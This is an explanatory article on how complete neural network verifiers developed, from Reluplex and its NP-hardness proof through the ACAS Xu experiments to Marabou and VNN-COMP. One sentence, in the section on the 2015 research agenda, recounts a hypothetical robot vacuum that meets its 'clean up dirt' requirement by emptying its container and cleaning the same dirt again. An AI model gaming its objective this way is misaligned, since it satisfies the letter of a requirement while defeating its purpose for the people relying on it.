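# How complete neural network verifiers scaled from Reluplex to VNN-COMP

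## What it means to verify a learned network, and what was hoped for in 2015

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove what a trained neural network will do. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a precise claim about its outputs, and tries to prove that the claim holds for every input in some set, usually an infinite one. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the claim or finds an input that violates it. The methods come from formal verification, the older field of proving properties of hardware and ordinary programs. In 2017 a tool called Reluplex made it feasible to verify networks of a few hundred neurons, and since 2020 research groups have entered their verifiers in a yearly contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP).

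Demand for verification comes from uses where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as self-driving cars, malware detection and aircraft control. An engineer can read a conventional program line by line and reason about what it does, but nobody wrote the rules inside a trained network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Reluplex* that manual reasoning about large networks is impossible.

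### Networks and their properties

A neural network computes a list of output numbers from a list of input numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or the readings of a sensor. The values pass through one or more hidden layers, each made up of simple units called neurons (or nodes), and then through an output layer. A neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (its bias) and applies an activation function to the resulting sum, z. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. During training, a program adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs on a collection of examples come close to the desired ones. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network is an ordinary arithmetic formula, though possibly a very long one.

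The most important activation function here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z). The neuron is on when z is positive and outputs z, and it is off when z is negative and outputs 0. It is linear in either state, so a network whose neurons all stayed in one state would be equivalent to a single linear formula that standard methods handle easily. Verification is difficult because neurons can switch states as the input changes.

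A program that calculates factorials is correct if it always returns the factorial, and one can try to prove that it does. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls this kind of proof unrealistic for deep learning, because nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat or to translate English into Hindi correctly. People train networks for these tasks because they cannot write the definition down. They can often write down narrower requirements, however, such as that a controller should never let its robot exceed a certain speed, or that a collision-avoidance network should turn the aircraft right if an intruder approaches from the left.

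Each of these is a property in the technical sense, meaning an input region paired with an output condition that must hold for every input in the region. Both parts are usually written as linear inequalities. Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. Its input region contains every input that differs from a given one, such as a photograph, by at most a small amount ε in each of its numbers, and its output condition is that the network's classification stays the same. Albarghouthi says local robustness is popular because it is generic, requiring no knowledge of the task, and because networks are notoriously fragile under small changes.

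### Proof, refutation and testing

A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input inside the region whose output violates the condition. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. If it finds one, it has refuted the property, and anyone can check the result by running the network on that input. The literature uses terms from logic for the outcome of the search, UNSAT (unsatisfiable) when no counterexample exists and SAT (satisfiable) when one does, so UNSAT means the property holds. An instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit, and a verifier solves it by proving or refuting the property before time runs out.

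A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. It is complete if, given unlimited time, it proves or disproves the property in every instance. In practice, a complete verifier may well run out of time on an instance that matters. A sound but incomplete verifier proves some true properties and gives up on others without a verdict.

Unlike verification, testing checks only a finite number of inputs. One bad output refutes a property, just as a verifier's counterexample would. But a good output doesn't prove that nearby inputs also satisfy the property, and even a small region of real numbers contains infinitely many inputs. If random sampling finds no violation, that supports a claim about how probable violations are. Such a claim may be enough for an engineer when inputs arrive by chance, but it is much less reassuring when violations are rare and severe, or when an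 adversary picks the input.

### A two-neuron example

A very small network is enough to show what a proof involves. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 − x2
- y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

The claim to verify is that the output condition y ≤ 2.5 holds for every input in a square region.

Both neurons are unstable, meaning each is on for some inputs in the square and off for others, so there are four on/off patterns to consider. Within each pattern, each ReLU outputs either its input or zero, so y is a linear expression. The inputs that produce the pattern form a triangle covering a quarter of the square, and a linear expression over a triangle takes its largest value at a corner.

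| z1 | z2 | Inputs that give this pattern | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | −x1 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 | 2·x1 | 2, wherever x1 = 1 |
| on | off | −x2 ≤ x1 ≤ x2 | x1 + x2 | 2, at x1 = 1, x2 = 1 |
| off | on | x2 ≤ x1 ≤ −x2 | x1 − x2 | 2, at x1 = 1, x2 = −1 |
| off | off | x1 ≤ x2 ≤ −x1 | 0 | 0 |

The four triangles cover the whole square, so the argument applies to every input. The maximum of y is 2, which proves the claim y ≤ 2.5. If the claim had been y ≤ 1.5, the same procedure would have refuted it with a counterexample such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where y is 2. Testing a million random pairs would also never have produced a value above 2, but it would not have proved that no such value exists.

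This method is sound and complete for any ReLU network, since each pattern leaves only a linear problem, but the number of patterns doubles with every neuron. Ten neurons give 1,024 patterns and twenty give about a million, which a computer can still check. Each of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex has 300 ReLUs, which give 2^300, or roughly 2 × 10^90, patterns. A machine that checked a billion patterns every second would need more than 10^73 years. Many of these patterns correspond to no input, but a program that merely lists them has to examine each one to find that out. Katz and colleagues report that solvers run into this blow-up in practice as well as in theory, and that splitting every ReLU into its two cases works only for very small networks.

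### The research agenda of 2015

Two years before Reluplex, a conference on the future of AI led to a widely read statement of what researchers wanted from verification, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark wrote the article, which accompanied an open letter that had more than 8,000 signatures by February 2016.

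Russell and colleagues described verification as the question "Did I build the system right?" and thought it desirable, where possible, for systems in safety-critical situations. Their optimism came from ordinary software, where researchers had already checked a complete operating-system kernel, seL4, against a formal specification, with a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. AI systems could run on top of such verified software, and they wrote that "it should also be possible to verify the designs of the AI systems themselves". They were most hopeful about a "componentized architecture", in which an agent consists of distinct modules, such as a predictive model, a utility function and a learning element, and engineers combine guarantees about the modules into a guarantee about the whole. In the long run, if the theory of such combinations became well understood, "even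 very large systems can enjoy certain kinds of safety guarantees".

These hopes are conditional, and the article acknowledges the obstacles. It presents the environment as the most salient one. Correctness for traditional software is defined relative to "a fixed and known machine model", whereas AI systems, especially robots, act in surroundings "at best partially known by the system designer". Russell and colleagues suggested verifying that the system "acts correctly given the knowledge that it has", which avoids having to model the real environment.

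Learning makes verification harder because designers use learning algorithms when they lack knowledge at design time, and the same lack leaves them with less to base a proof on. Statistical learning theory supplies guarantees, typically that the error will be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Russell and colleagues objected that these results mostly cover somewhat unrealistic settings and even there require "prohibitively large sample sizes". Verification would also require proving that the software correctly implements the learning algorithm. They acknowledged some work on verifying neural network applications but concluded that "much remains to be done" before anyone could be confident that a learning agent "will learn to satisfy its design criteria" under realistic conditions.

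That last phrase concerns what an agent *will learn*, so a guarantee would have to cover the training process, perhaps before training has begun. A verifier of the kind described above checks only the parameters of a finished network. Further training changes those parameters, and the old proof no longer applies. Progress in verifying trained networks therefore addresses only the narrower part of what was hoped for in 2015.

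A successful proof would also leave open whether the property was the right one. Russell and colleagues wrote that a verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies certain requirements". Such a theorem can mislead if the assumptions are false or the requirements are badly chosen. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible meets that requirement by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. They treated the choice of requirements as a separate problem, validity, and held that "it is not possible to verify the specification", because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

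For the long term, Russell and colleagues added systems that modify or improve themselves and physical systems that nobody designed with verification in mind. For self-modifying systems, Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents us from simply using one formal system to establish that another, equally powerful one can be trusted.

### What verifiers could handle at the time

The 2015 article cited earlier work, including Pulina and Tacchella's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), a paper from the University of Genoa. The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) treats that paper as the point from which verifying networks became more than a theoretical possibility. The paper studied a network that predicts the position of an industrial robot arm's tip along one axis from the angles of the arm's six joints. The network had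 six inputs, one hidden layer of three neurons and one output, for a total of 25 parameters. Its hidden neurons used the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, instead of the ReLU.

All 141 training examples placed the tip within 0.35 metres of the centre, and the property to verify was that the network's prediction would never leave that range. The network's typical error on examples withheld from training was 0.024 metres, which Pulina and Tacchella considered very satisfactory for such applications. Yet their verifier, NeVer, found joint angles for which the prediction left the range, and it still found violations when they widened the limits to 0.45 and then 0.55 metres. The tightest limit it could prove was 0.575 metres, about 64% wider than the desired one. Measuring average error on test examples had not revealed these violations, which makes a clear case for proof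 over testing, even in so small a network.

NeVer could not handle the S-shaped curve directly, so it covered the curve with a row of boxes of width p. The curve's slope is at most 1/4, so boxes of height p/4 are tall enough to contain it. The boxed network is a relaxation, meaning that it allows everything the real network can do and more. A constraint solver then looked for a violation in the boxed network. If there was none, the real network was safe. If there was one, NeVer ran the real network on that input to check whether the violation was genuine. If it wasn't, NeVer shrank the boxes slightly and started again. The proof at 0.575 metres took eleven rounds and about six seconds.

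Greater precision made the solver much slower. On an easy version of the problem, with limits of 0.65 metres and a network with three hidden neurons, it took 0.13 seconds with boxes of width 0.5, 30 seconds with boxes of width 0.05, and about 27 hours with boxes of width 0.005.

Pulina and Tacchella also used the spurious violations to improve the network. They added one to the training set, with the correct answer from a simulator, and retrained. The provable limit fell from 0.575 to 0.4 metres, and to 0.355 after a second round. Ten control networks, each given a randomly chosen extra example in the first round, did worse, with limits between 0.47 and 0.6. But in some cases, after retraining with a single extra example, NeVer could no longer prove a limit it had proved before, which is a concern for systems that keep learning in use.

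*Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), a commentary on the paper, questions whether the property was worth proving, since a designer can keep an output within limits by clipping it, and geometry alone gives the position of the arm without learning. It is also unclear how the approach would extend to networks that classify. A stronger criticism in the commentary is the small scale of the example. A beginner's exercise in recognising handwritten digits already used tens or hundreds of neurons per layer and 60,000 training examples, and the leading image classifiers had tens of millions of parameters.

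In a follow-up study, Pulina and Tacchella (2012) tested the best general-purpose solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) on the problem. These programs decide whether a mixture of logical and arithmetical constraints has a solution. The study called network verification an outstanding challenge for them. According to Katz and colleagues, the largest networks it verified had 20 hidden neurons; in 2017 they still put the limit of specialised tools at a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Verifiers now handle far larger networks, but in 2015, when Russell and colleagues wrote that much remained to be done, this was roughly the largest size for which anyone could prove anything without heavy simplifying assumptions.

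## Why verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard

Listing every on/off pattern takes far too long even for a network of 300 neurons. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, gives strong reasons to think that no other method is fast on every network either. In an appendix to the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general algorithm in decades of trying.

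### NP and NP-hardness

In complexity theory, a problem is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a given property has a counterexample on a given network. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the question's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of problems that have a fast algorithm. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a fast algorithm can check, even if finding one takes much longer.

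A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and it is NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP are different, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm.

### A certificate for a counterexample

The obvious certificate for membership in NP is a counterexample, since running the network on it is a quick check. Katz and colleagues gave this argument, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out a gap. A certificate has to be short, but the inputs are real numbers, and the argument does not limit how many digits a counterexample might need.

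They used the on/off pattern as the certificate instead, which takes one bit per ReLU. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU becomes a pair of linear constraints, one on the sign of its input and one on its output. Together with the property's inequalities, these constraints form a linear program, which known algorithms can solve quickly. In the two-neuron example, the claim y ≤ 1.5 is false. When both neurons are on, the constraints for a counterexample are x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0, y = 2·x1 and y > 1.5, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The point x1 = 1, x2 = 0 satisfies them, so the pattern certifies that a counterexample exists.

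Verification is fast for any class of networks with a fixed number of ReLUs, because a verifier can try every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs and solve one linear program for each. Sälzer and Lange concluded that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs.

### Turning a logic formula into a network

To show that a problem is NP-hard, it is enough to take a problem already known to be NP-hard and translate it, fast, into the new one. Katz and colleagues started from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has variables that are each true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true at once. Here is a formula with three variables and three clauses:

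- a or b or c
- not a, or not b, or c
- not a, or b, or not c

The translation gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A negated variable becomes 1 − x. A clause with literals q1, q2 and q3 becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

If all three literals are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the clause has the value 0. If one or more literals are 1, the sum inside the ReLU is zero or negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause has the value 1. A linear formula could not do this, since its value would keep rising with each extra true literal.

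The output y is the sum of the clause values, so with 0/1 inputs it equals the number of true clauses. The property to verify is that y never reaches 3, and a counterexample is an assignment that satisfies the formula.

| a, b, c | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

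The third row is a genuine solution, but the last row is not, because each variable must be either true or false. For any formula, setting every input to ½ makes every literal ½, so the three literals in each clause add up to 1.5 and the clause has the value 1. Without a further restriction, the network would therefore have a counterexample for every formula, including those with no solution.

### Forcing the inputs to be 0 or 1

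The input region cannot supply this restriction. Linear inequalities that allow both 0 and 1 also allow everything in between. Katz and colleagues therefore added a small extra piece of network for each input x, which computes

g = ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for some very small constant ε (unrelated to the ε of local robustness). As x goes from 0 to 1, g falls from ε to 0, stays at 0 across the middle, and climbs back to ε at the very end. They required g to lie between 0 and ε, and stated that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 would pass.

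Every x between 0 and 1 passes. Sälzer and Lange gave the example x = 2ε, where g is 0. Because ½ also passes, the construction as first published has the defect shown in the last row of the table.

A small change repairs the proof. Requiring g to equal ε exactly leaves only x = 0 and x = 1. Sälzer and Lange's version amounts to choosing ε = ½, which makes g the distance between x and ½. Only 0 and 1 are exactly ½ away from ½, so the proof no longer needs to restrict the inputs to a range. They found fault with the original proof but saw no reason to doubt its claim of NP-completeness, and they noted that a 2021 extended version of the Reluplex paper fixes this part slightly differently.

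### Hardness in very simple networks

Sälzer and Lange showed that verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Their network adds up the distances of all the inputs from ½ and then subtracts ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) for every clause. With v variables and inputs between 0 and 1, the distances add up to at most v/2, a total reached only when every input is 0 or 1. Each false clause then subtracts 1. The output can therefore reach v/2 exactly when the formula has a solution. For the formula above, the network has nine ReLUs, and the claim to verify is that its output stays below 1.5. The input 1, 0, 0 gives exactly 1.5, so the claim is false. The input 1, 1, 0 gives 0.5, and the half-true input gives 0.

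The problem also stays NP-hard when each ReLU receives only one non-zero input, and when every weight and bias is zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number. Ordinary networks easily meet these weak conditions, so Sälzer and Lange doubted that anyone would find a practically relevant class of networks that is always fast to verify.

A smaller input region doesn't remove the difficulty either. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output, over any input region that contains a ball, however small. They concluded that the difficulty is intrinsic to the ReLU layer. For a particular network, a smaller region may well leave fewer unstable neurons and so make the proof easier, but this isn't guaranteed in general.

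### Why proofs can be longer than refutations

The argument so far concerns finding a counterexample. Deciding whether a property holds, meaning that no counterexample exists, is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. When a property is false, a suitable on/off pattern serves as that certificate. No one knows of a similarly short certificate for every true property. If such certificates existed, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

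If they are right, some true properties have shortest proofs that grow faster than any fixed power of the network's size, whatever proof format a verifier uses. Checking the on/off patterns one by one, as in the two-neuron example, soon makes proofs impractically long, so a verifier needs arguments that cover many patterns at once.

VNN-COMP reflects this asymmetry. A tool that reports a violation must submit the offending input, which the organisers run through the network, but a tool can report that a property holds (UNSAT) without submitting a proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists mandatory proofs for UNSAT verdicts as a longer-term goal.

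### Approximate answers

Many NP-hard problems become easy when an approximate answer is enough. For robustness, the natural quantity to approximate is the size of the smallest input change that alters the network's decision. A method that always returned a safe radius at least half that size would be very useful.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) that, if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the smallest adversarial change within a factor of about ln n of its true size, where n is the number of neurons. Their result measures the size of a change as the sum of the absolute changes to all the inputs. The factor grows slowly with n and is about 9 for 10,000 neurons.

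The proof starts from the set-cover problem. Given a list of jobs and a list of workers who can each do some of them, the task is to find the smallest team that covers every job. The network has one input per worker, each starting at 0. Raising an input almost to 1 represents hiring that worker, and smaller increases don't count. The output becomes positive only when the team covers every job, so the smallest change that makes it positive corresponds to the smallest team. Earlier work had shown that no fast algorithm approximates set cover within this factor unless P = NP.

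The theorem does not cover the more common kind of local robustness, in which each input number may change separately by up to ε. For the related task of finding a network's largest output, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. However loose the factor, an algorithm must still distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one, which is already hard.

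### Networks with few inputs

The 3-SAT construction needs one input for each variable, but the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs. With so few inputs, most on/off patterns never occur. Each neuron in the first hidden layer divides the input space along a flat boundary, just as the two neurons in the small example divide the square into four triangles. In a low-dimensional space, these boundaries create far fewer pieces than there are on/off patterns. For d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each, the number of pieces grows at most like n^(h·d). An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the bound is roughly 50^30, or about 10^51. That is far below the 2 × 10^90 possible patterns, but still too many to enumerate.

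When d and h are fixed, n^(h·d) is a fixed power of n, so the problem is in P, but the exponent h·d can be large. A much better algorithm would confine the effect of d to a separate factor, with a running time such as 2^d · n³. Froese, Grillo and Skutella found an algorithm of this kind for a related problem, deciding whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output.

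Froese and colleagues showed that, even for networks with few inputs, no verifier can be much faster in the worst case than one that checks the network's linear pieces one by one. Their result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. They started with the problem of finding k mutually connected nodes, each of a different colour, in a graph. They translated it into verifying a one-hidden-layer network whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to k. A much faster verifier for networks with few inputs would therefore find such groups of nodes much faster than most researchers think possible. Depth alone can also make verification hard, since it is NP-hard even for networks with a single input if the number of layers can grow.

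### What worst-case hardness leaves open

These theorems concern how the difficulty of verifying the hardest networks grows with network size. They don't rule out proofs for a particular network, and the networks that people train may not resemble encoded formulas. Katz and colleagues expected their solver to perform poorly in the worst case but reasonably in practice, as solvers for logical formulas already had. Weng and colleagues presented their hardness theorem alongside a fast method that had no guaranteed approximation factor but came within a factor of two to three of the true minimum change on small networks.

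VNN-COMP's tests include logical formulas encoded as networks. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the SAT ReLU benchmark from 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable and half not. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Each becomes a network whose single hidden layer has one neuron per clause and two per variable, so the largest possible network has 700 hidden neurons. One output indicates whether the formula is satisfied, and the other becomes positive if any input is neither 0 nor 1. Manino knew in advance whether each formula was satisfiable, so a wrong verdict exposes a bug in the verifier.

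Ladner and colleagues explain that the time limits within a benchmark may total at most six hours, which leaves an average of 3.6 minutes per formula. Success on this benchmark would not conflict with NP-hardness, because the formulas are small. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible assignments, but ordinary SAT solvers, which work on the formula directly, typically solve random formulas of this size in well under a second.

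## Reluplex and verification by constraint solving

Reluplex, introduced in 2017, was the first verifier to handle networks of several hundred neurons, and it grew out of solvers for logical formulas. Its approach, called constraint solving, encodes the network and the negation of the property as a single set of constraints, so that any solution is a counterexample. Two later tools, Marabou and NeuralSAT, developed the approach further.

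### SMT solving and the simplex method

An SMT solver combines a SAT engine, which handles the logical structure by choosing which alternatives to try, with a theory solver, which checks whether the resulting arithmetic constraints are consistent. A ReLU with input z and output r fits this format because either z ≥ 0 and r = z, or z ≤ 0 and r = 0. The SAT engine picks one alternative for each ReLU and passes the resulting linear problem to the theory solver, but it may have to repeat this for every combination of alternatives.

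For the linear part, many solvers use the simplex method, which looks for values that satisfy a set of linear equations and keep every variable between its lower and upper bounds. Each equation has one variable alone on the left, whose value is determined by the variables on the right. Simplex can change a right-hand variable directly, a step called an update. To change a left-hand variable, it first performs a pivot, which rearranges the equation to swap that variable with one on the right and substitutes the new equation into all the others.

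The equations hold throughout, but variables may lie outside their bounds. Simplex brings them back one at a time, though each correction can push another variable out. If a left-hand variable is outside its bounds and no right-hand variable can move to bring it closer to them, the constraints have no solution.

### How Reluplex handles a ReLU

Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", extends this tolerance to ReLUs. It gives each ReLU two variables, z for the input and r for the output. The equations connect z to the previous layer and r to the next, but r does not have to equal max(0, z) at first.

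Reluplex begins by bringing all variables within their bounds. It then looks for a pair (z, r) that breaks the ReLU relation and repairs it, either by setting r to max(0, z) or by changing z to match r. If the variable it needs to change is on the left of an equation, Reluplex pivots first. A repair may push other variables out of bounds, so Reluplex fixes those before repairing the next pair. When all bounds and ReLU relations hold, the current values describe a real run of the network, and the input is a counterexample.

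Repairs alone might go on forever, so Reluplex counts them. After five repairs to the same ReLU, it splits that ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case and searches each separately. Katz and colleagues chose five by experiment. The search must eventually end, because once every ReLU is split, the network is an ordinary linear problem.

Reluplex also uses the equations to tighten bounds. Suppose r1 = y − r2, where y is at least 2.5 and r2 is at most 2. Then r1 is at least 0.5, whatever values the variables currently have. A positive lower bound on either variable of a pair means the ReLU is on in every remaining solution, and a negative upper bound on its input means it is off. In both cases the ReLU becomes linear and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds fixed all the others as on or off.

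When a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current case is impossible, and Reluplex works out which split caused the contradiction. If eight nested splits are in force but the fifth already made the contradiction inevitable, the search can discard the sixth, seventh and eighth in one step.

### The two-neuron example

To check the claim y ≤ 2.5, Reluplex looks for an input in the square with y ≥ 2.5. The equations are z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2 and y = r1 + r2, and every variable starts at 0. (The full algorithm adds an auxiliary variable to each equation, which makes no difference here.) One possible sequence of steps is:

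| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | r1 | z2 | r2 | y | Next problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 2.5 |
| Raise y, with r1 following | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | r1 should be 0 |
| Raise z1 to match r1, with x1 following | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | x1 is above 1 |
| Lower x1 to 1, with x2 following | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | x2 is above 1 |
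| Lower x2 to 1, with z1 following | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | r1 should be 2 |
| Lower r1 to 2, with r2 following | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | r2 should be 0 |

The last repair only moves an error of 0.5 from the first ReLU to the second. No further repair can remove it, because the network's true output never exceeds 2 in the square. Without tighter bounds, Reluplex would keep moving the error until it reached the limit of five repairs and split a neuron.

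Bound tightening proves the claim sooner, without any splits. Since z1 and z2 are at most 2, so are r1 and r2. If y is at least 2.5, r1 and r2 must each be at least 0.5, so both neurons are on. Then y = z1 + z2 = 2·x1, so x1 must be at least 1.25, which contradicts its upper bound of 1.

The same rules can disprove the claim y ≤ 1.5 with three repairs, again without a split, by reaching the counterexample x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, where y = 2.

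### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system reads the positions and speeds of two aircraft and advises one of them whether to turn. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and the size worried them because certified aircraft hardware has limited memory. A set of 45 neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes.

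Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Two more quantities determine which network is used: the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The first has five possible values and the second has nine, which gives 45 combinations. Each network outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, which calls for no turn, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

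Earlier certification work had run collision-avoidance systems through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but even that many tests leave gaps between the tested points.

### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on just one. Each time below is the total for the solved instances in that row.

| Property | Outcome | Time | Splits |
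|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict is never the worst-scoring advisory | 1 proved | 8 minutes | 88,388 |
| | 35 refuted | 23 hours | 284,515 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 proved | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
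| 4. Slower intruder straight ahead and moving away: never clear of conflict | 42 proved | 3.5 hours | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 proved | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 proved | 50 hours | 548,496 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timed out | – | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | 1 refuted | 11 hours | 116,697 |
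| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": strong left | 1 proved | 28 hours | 227,002 |
| 10. Distant intruder, on another network: clear of conflict | 1 proved | 5.5 hours | 88,520 |

Reluplex solved 166 of the 171 instances in about ten days of total running time. For each property, the maximum number of nested splits averaged 69 or fewer, so most of a network's 300 ReLUs never needed to be split.

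The size of the input region probably explains much of the variation in solving time. Property 4 confines the intruder to a narrow range of distances and angles and took about five minutes per network. Property 1 puts no restriction on either angle and took about 2.7 hours per network solved. Property 7, which timed out, covers every direction and heading.

Property 2 failed on 35 of the networks because they strongly tended to repeat their previous advisory. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, so the fault lay with the property. The counterexample to property 8, however, confirmed a real disagreement with the lookup table. This disagreement had already shown up in simulations, and the plan was to correct it by retraining the network.

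The researchers also tested local robustness around five arbitrary inputs to one network. For one input, Reluplex needed six seconds to prove robustness to changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. A stricter property, global robustness, requires similar outputs for any two nearby inputs anywhere in the input space. Checking it takes two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and Reluplex could prove it only for small networks.

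Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose tools on eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none of them. Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three in a second each but timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

All eight queries had solutions, however, so the comparison measured how well the tools found violations and showed little about how well they could prove properties. It may also have put Gurobi at a disadvantage, because its encoding used the same very large constant for every ReLU. Bounds calculated for each neuron would have given it tighter constraints.

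Later verifiers handled these networks much more easily. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) reports that the tool nnenum solved all 186 instances of the standard ACAS Xu benchmark, with a limit of 15 minutes for each. VNN-COMP still includes this benchmark in 2026.

### What held Reluplex back

Reluplex runs simplex separately for every case in its search, and Katz and colleagues wrote that a large network can require millions of pivots. Exact fractions would have made each pivot at least ten times slower, so they used floating-point numbers, which introduce rounding errors. The program measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded one millionth. The algorithm is provably sound and complete, but they acknowledged that this precaution does not guarantee the soundness of the program that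 produced the 2017 results.

The bounds were also loose, because Reluplex derives them from one equation at a time. In the two-neuron example, r1 and r2 can each reach 2, so the equation y = r1 + r2 gives an upper limit of 4. The true maximum is 2, since no input makes both large at once. In a deep network this excess builds up from layer to layer, and looser bounds settle fewer neurons. Finally, the published design tries cases one after another and doesn't use parallel processors or graphics chips (GPUs). The paper doesn't measure the effect of each limitation, but Reluplex's successors addressed all of them.

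Reluplex accepts only fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all the values from the previous layer, but image classifiers usually begin with convolutional layers, which scan small patches of the image. Xu, Li and colleagues extended Reluplex to these classifiers in *Conv-Reluplex*. They ran an image through the convolutional layers, stored the resulting features, and used Reluplex to check the remaining layers for all feature values close to the stored ones. When Reluplex found a counterexample, they tried to construct a matching image by working backwards through the earlier layers, and discarded the counterexample if no such image existed.

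For one handwritten 6, the check found no misclassification when each feature could change by 0.2, but at 0.3 the network could misclassify it as a 5. Retraining on 300 of the constructed images raised accuracy on held-out images of the same kind from 0% to 99.65%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. The method is therefore useful for finding training examples. It is less useful for verification, because a proof covers a region of features without establishing how much the pixels may change. It also does not make Reluplex faster.

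### Marabou

Marabou, released in 2019, began as a complete rewrite of Reluplex. According to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), the first version had its own linear-programming engine but only a limited ability to reason about the network as a whole. Version 2.0 changed much of the design.

Before examining each new case, Marabou 2.0 computes bounds layer by layer through the whole network and uses them in its search. These bounds reflect how neurons depend on shared inputs, unlike those in Reluplex, which are derived from one equation at a time. Marabou can also divide a query among several processors. By default, it splits the input region for networks with up to ten inputs and splits ReLUs for networks with more.

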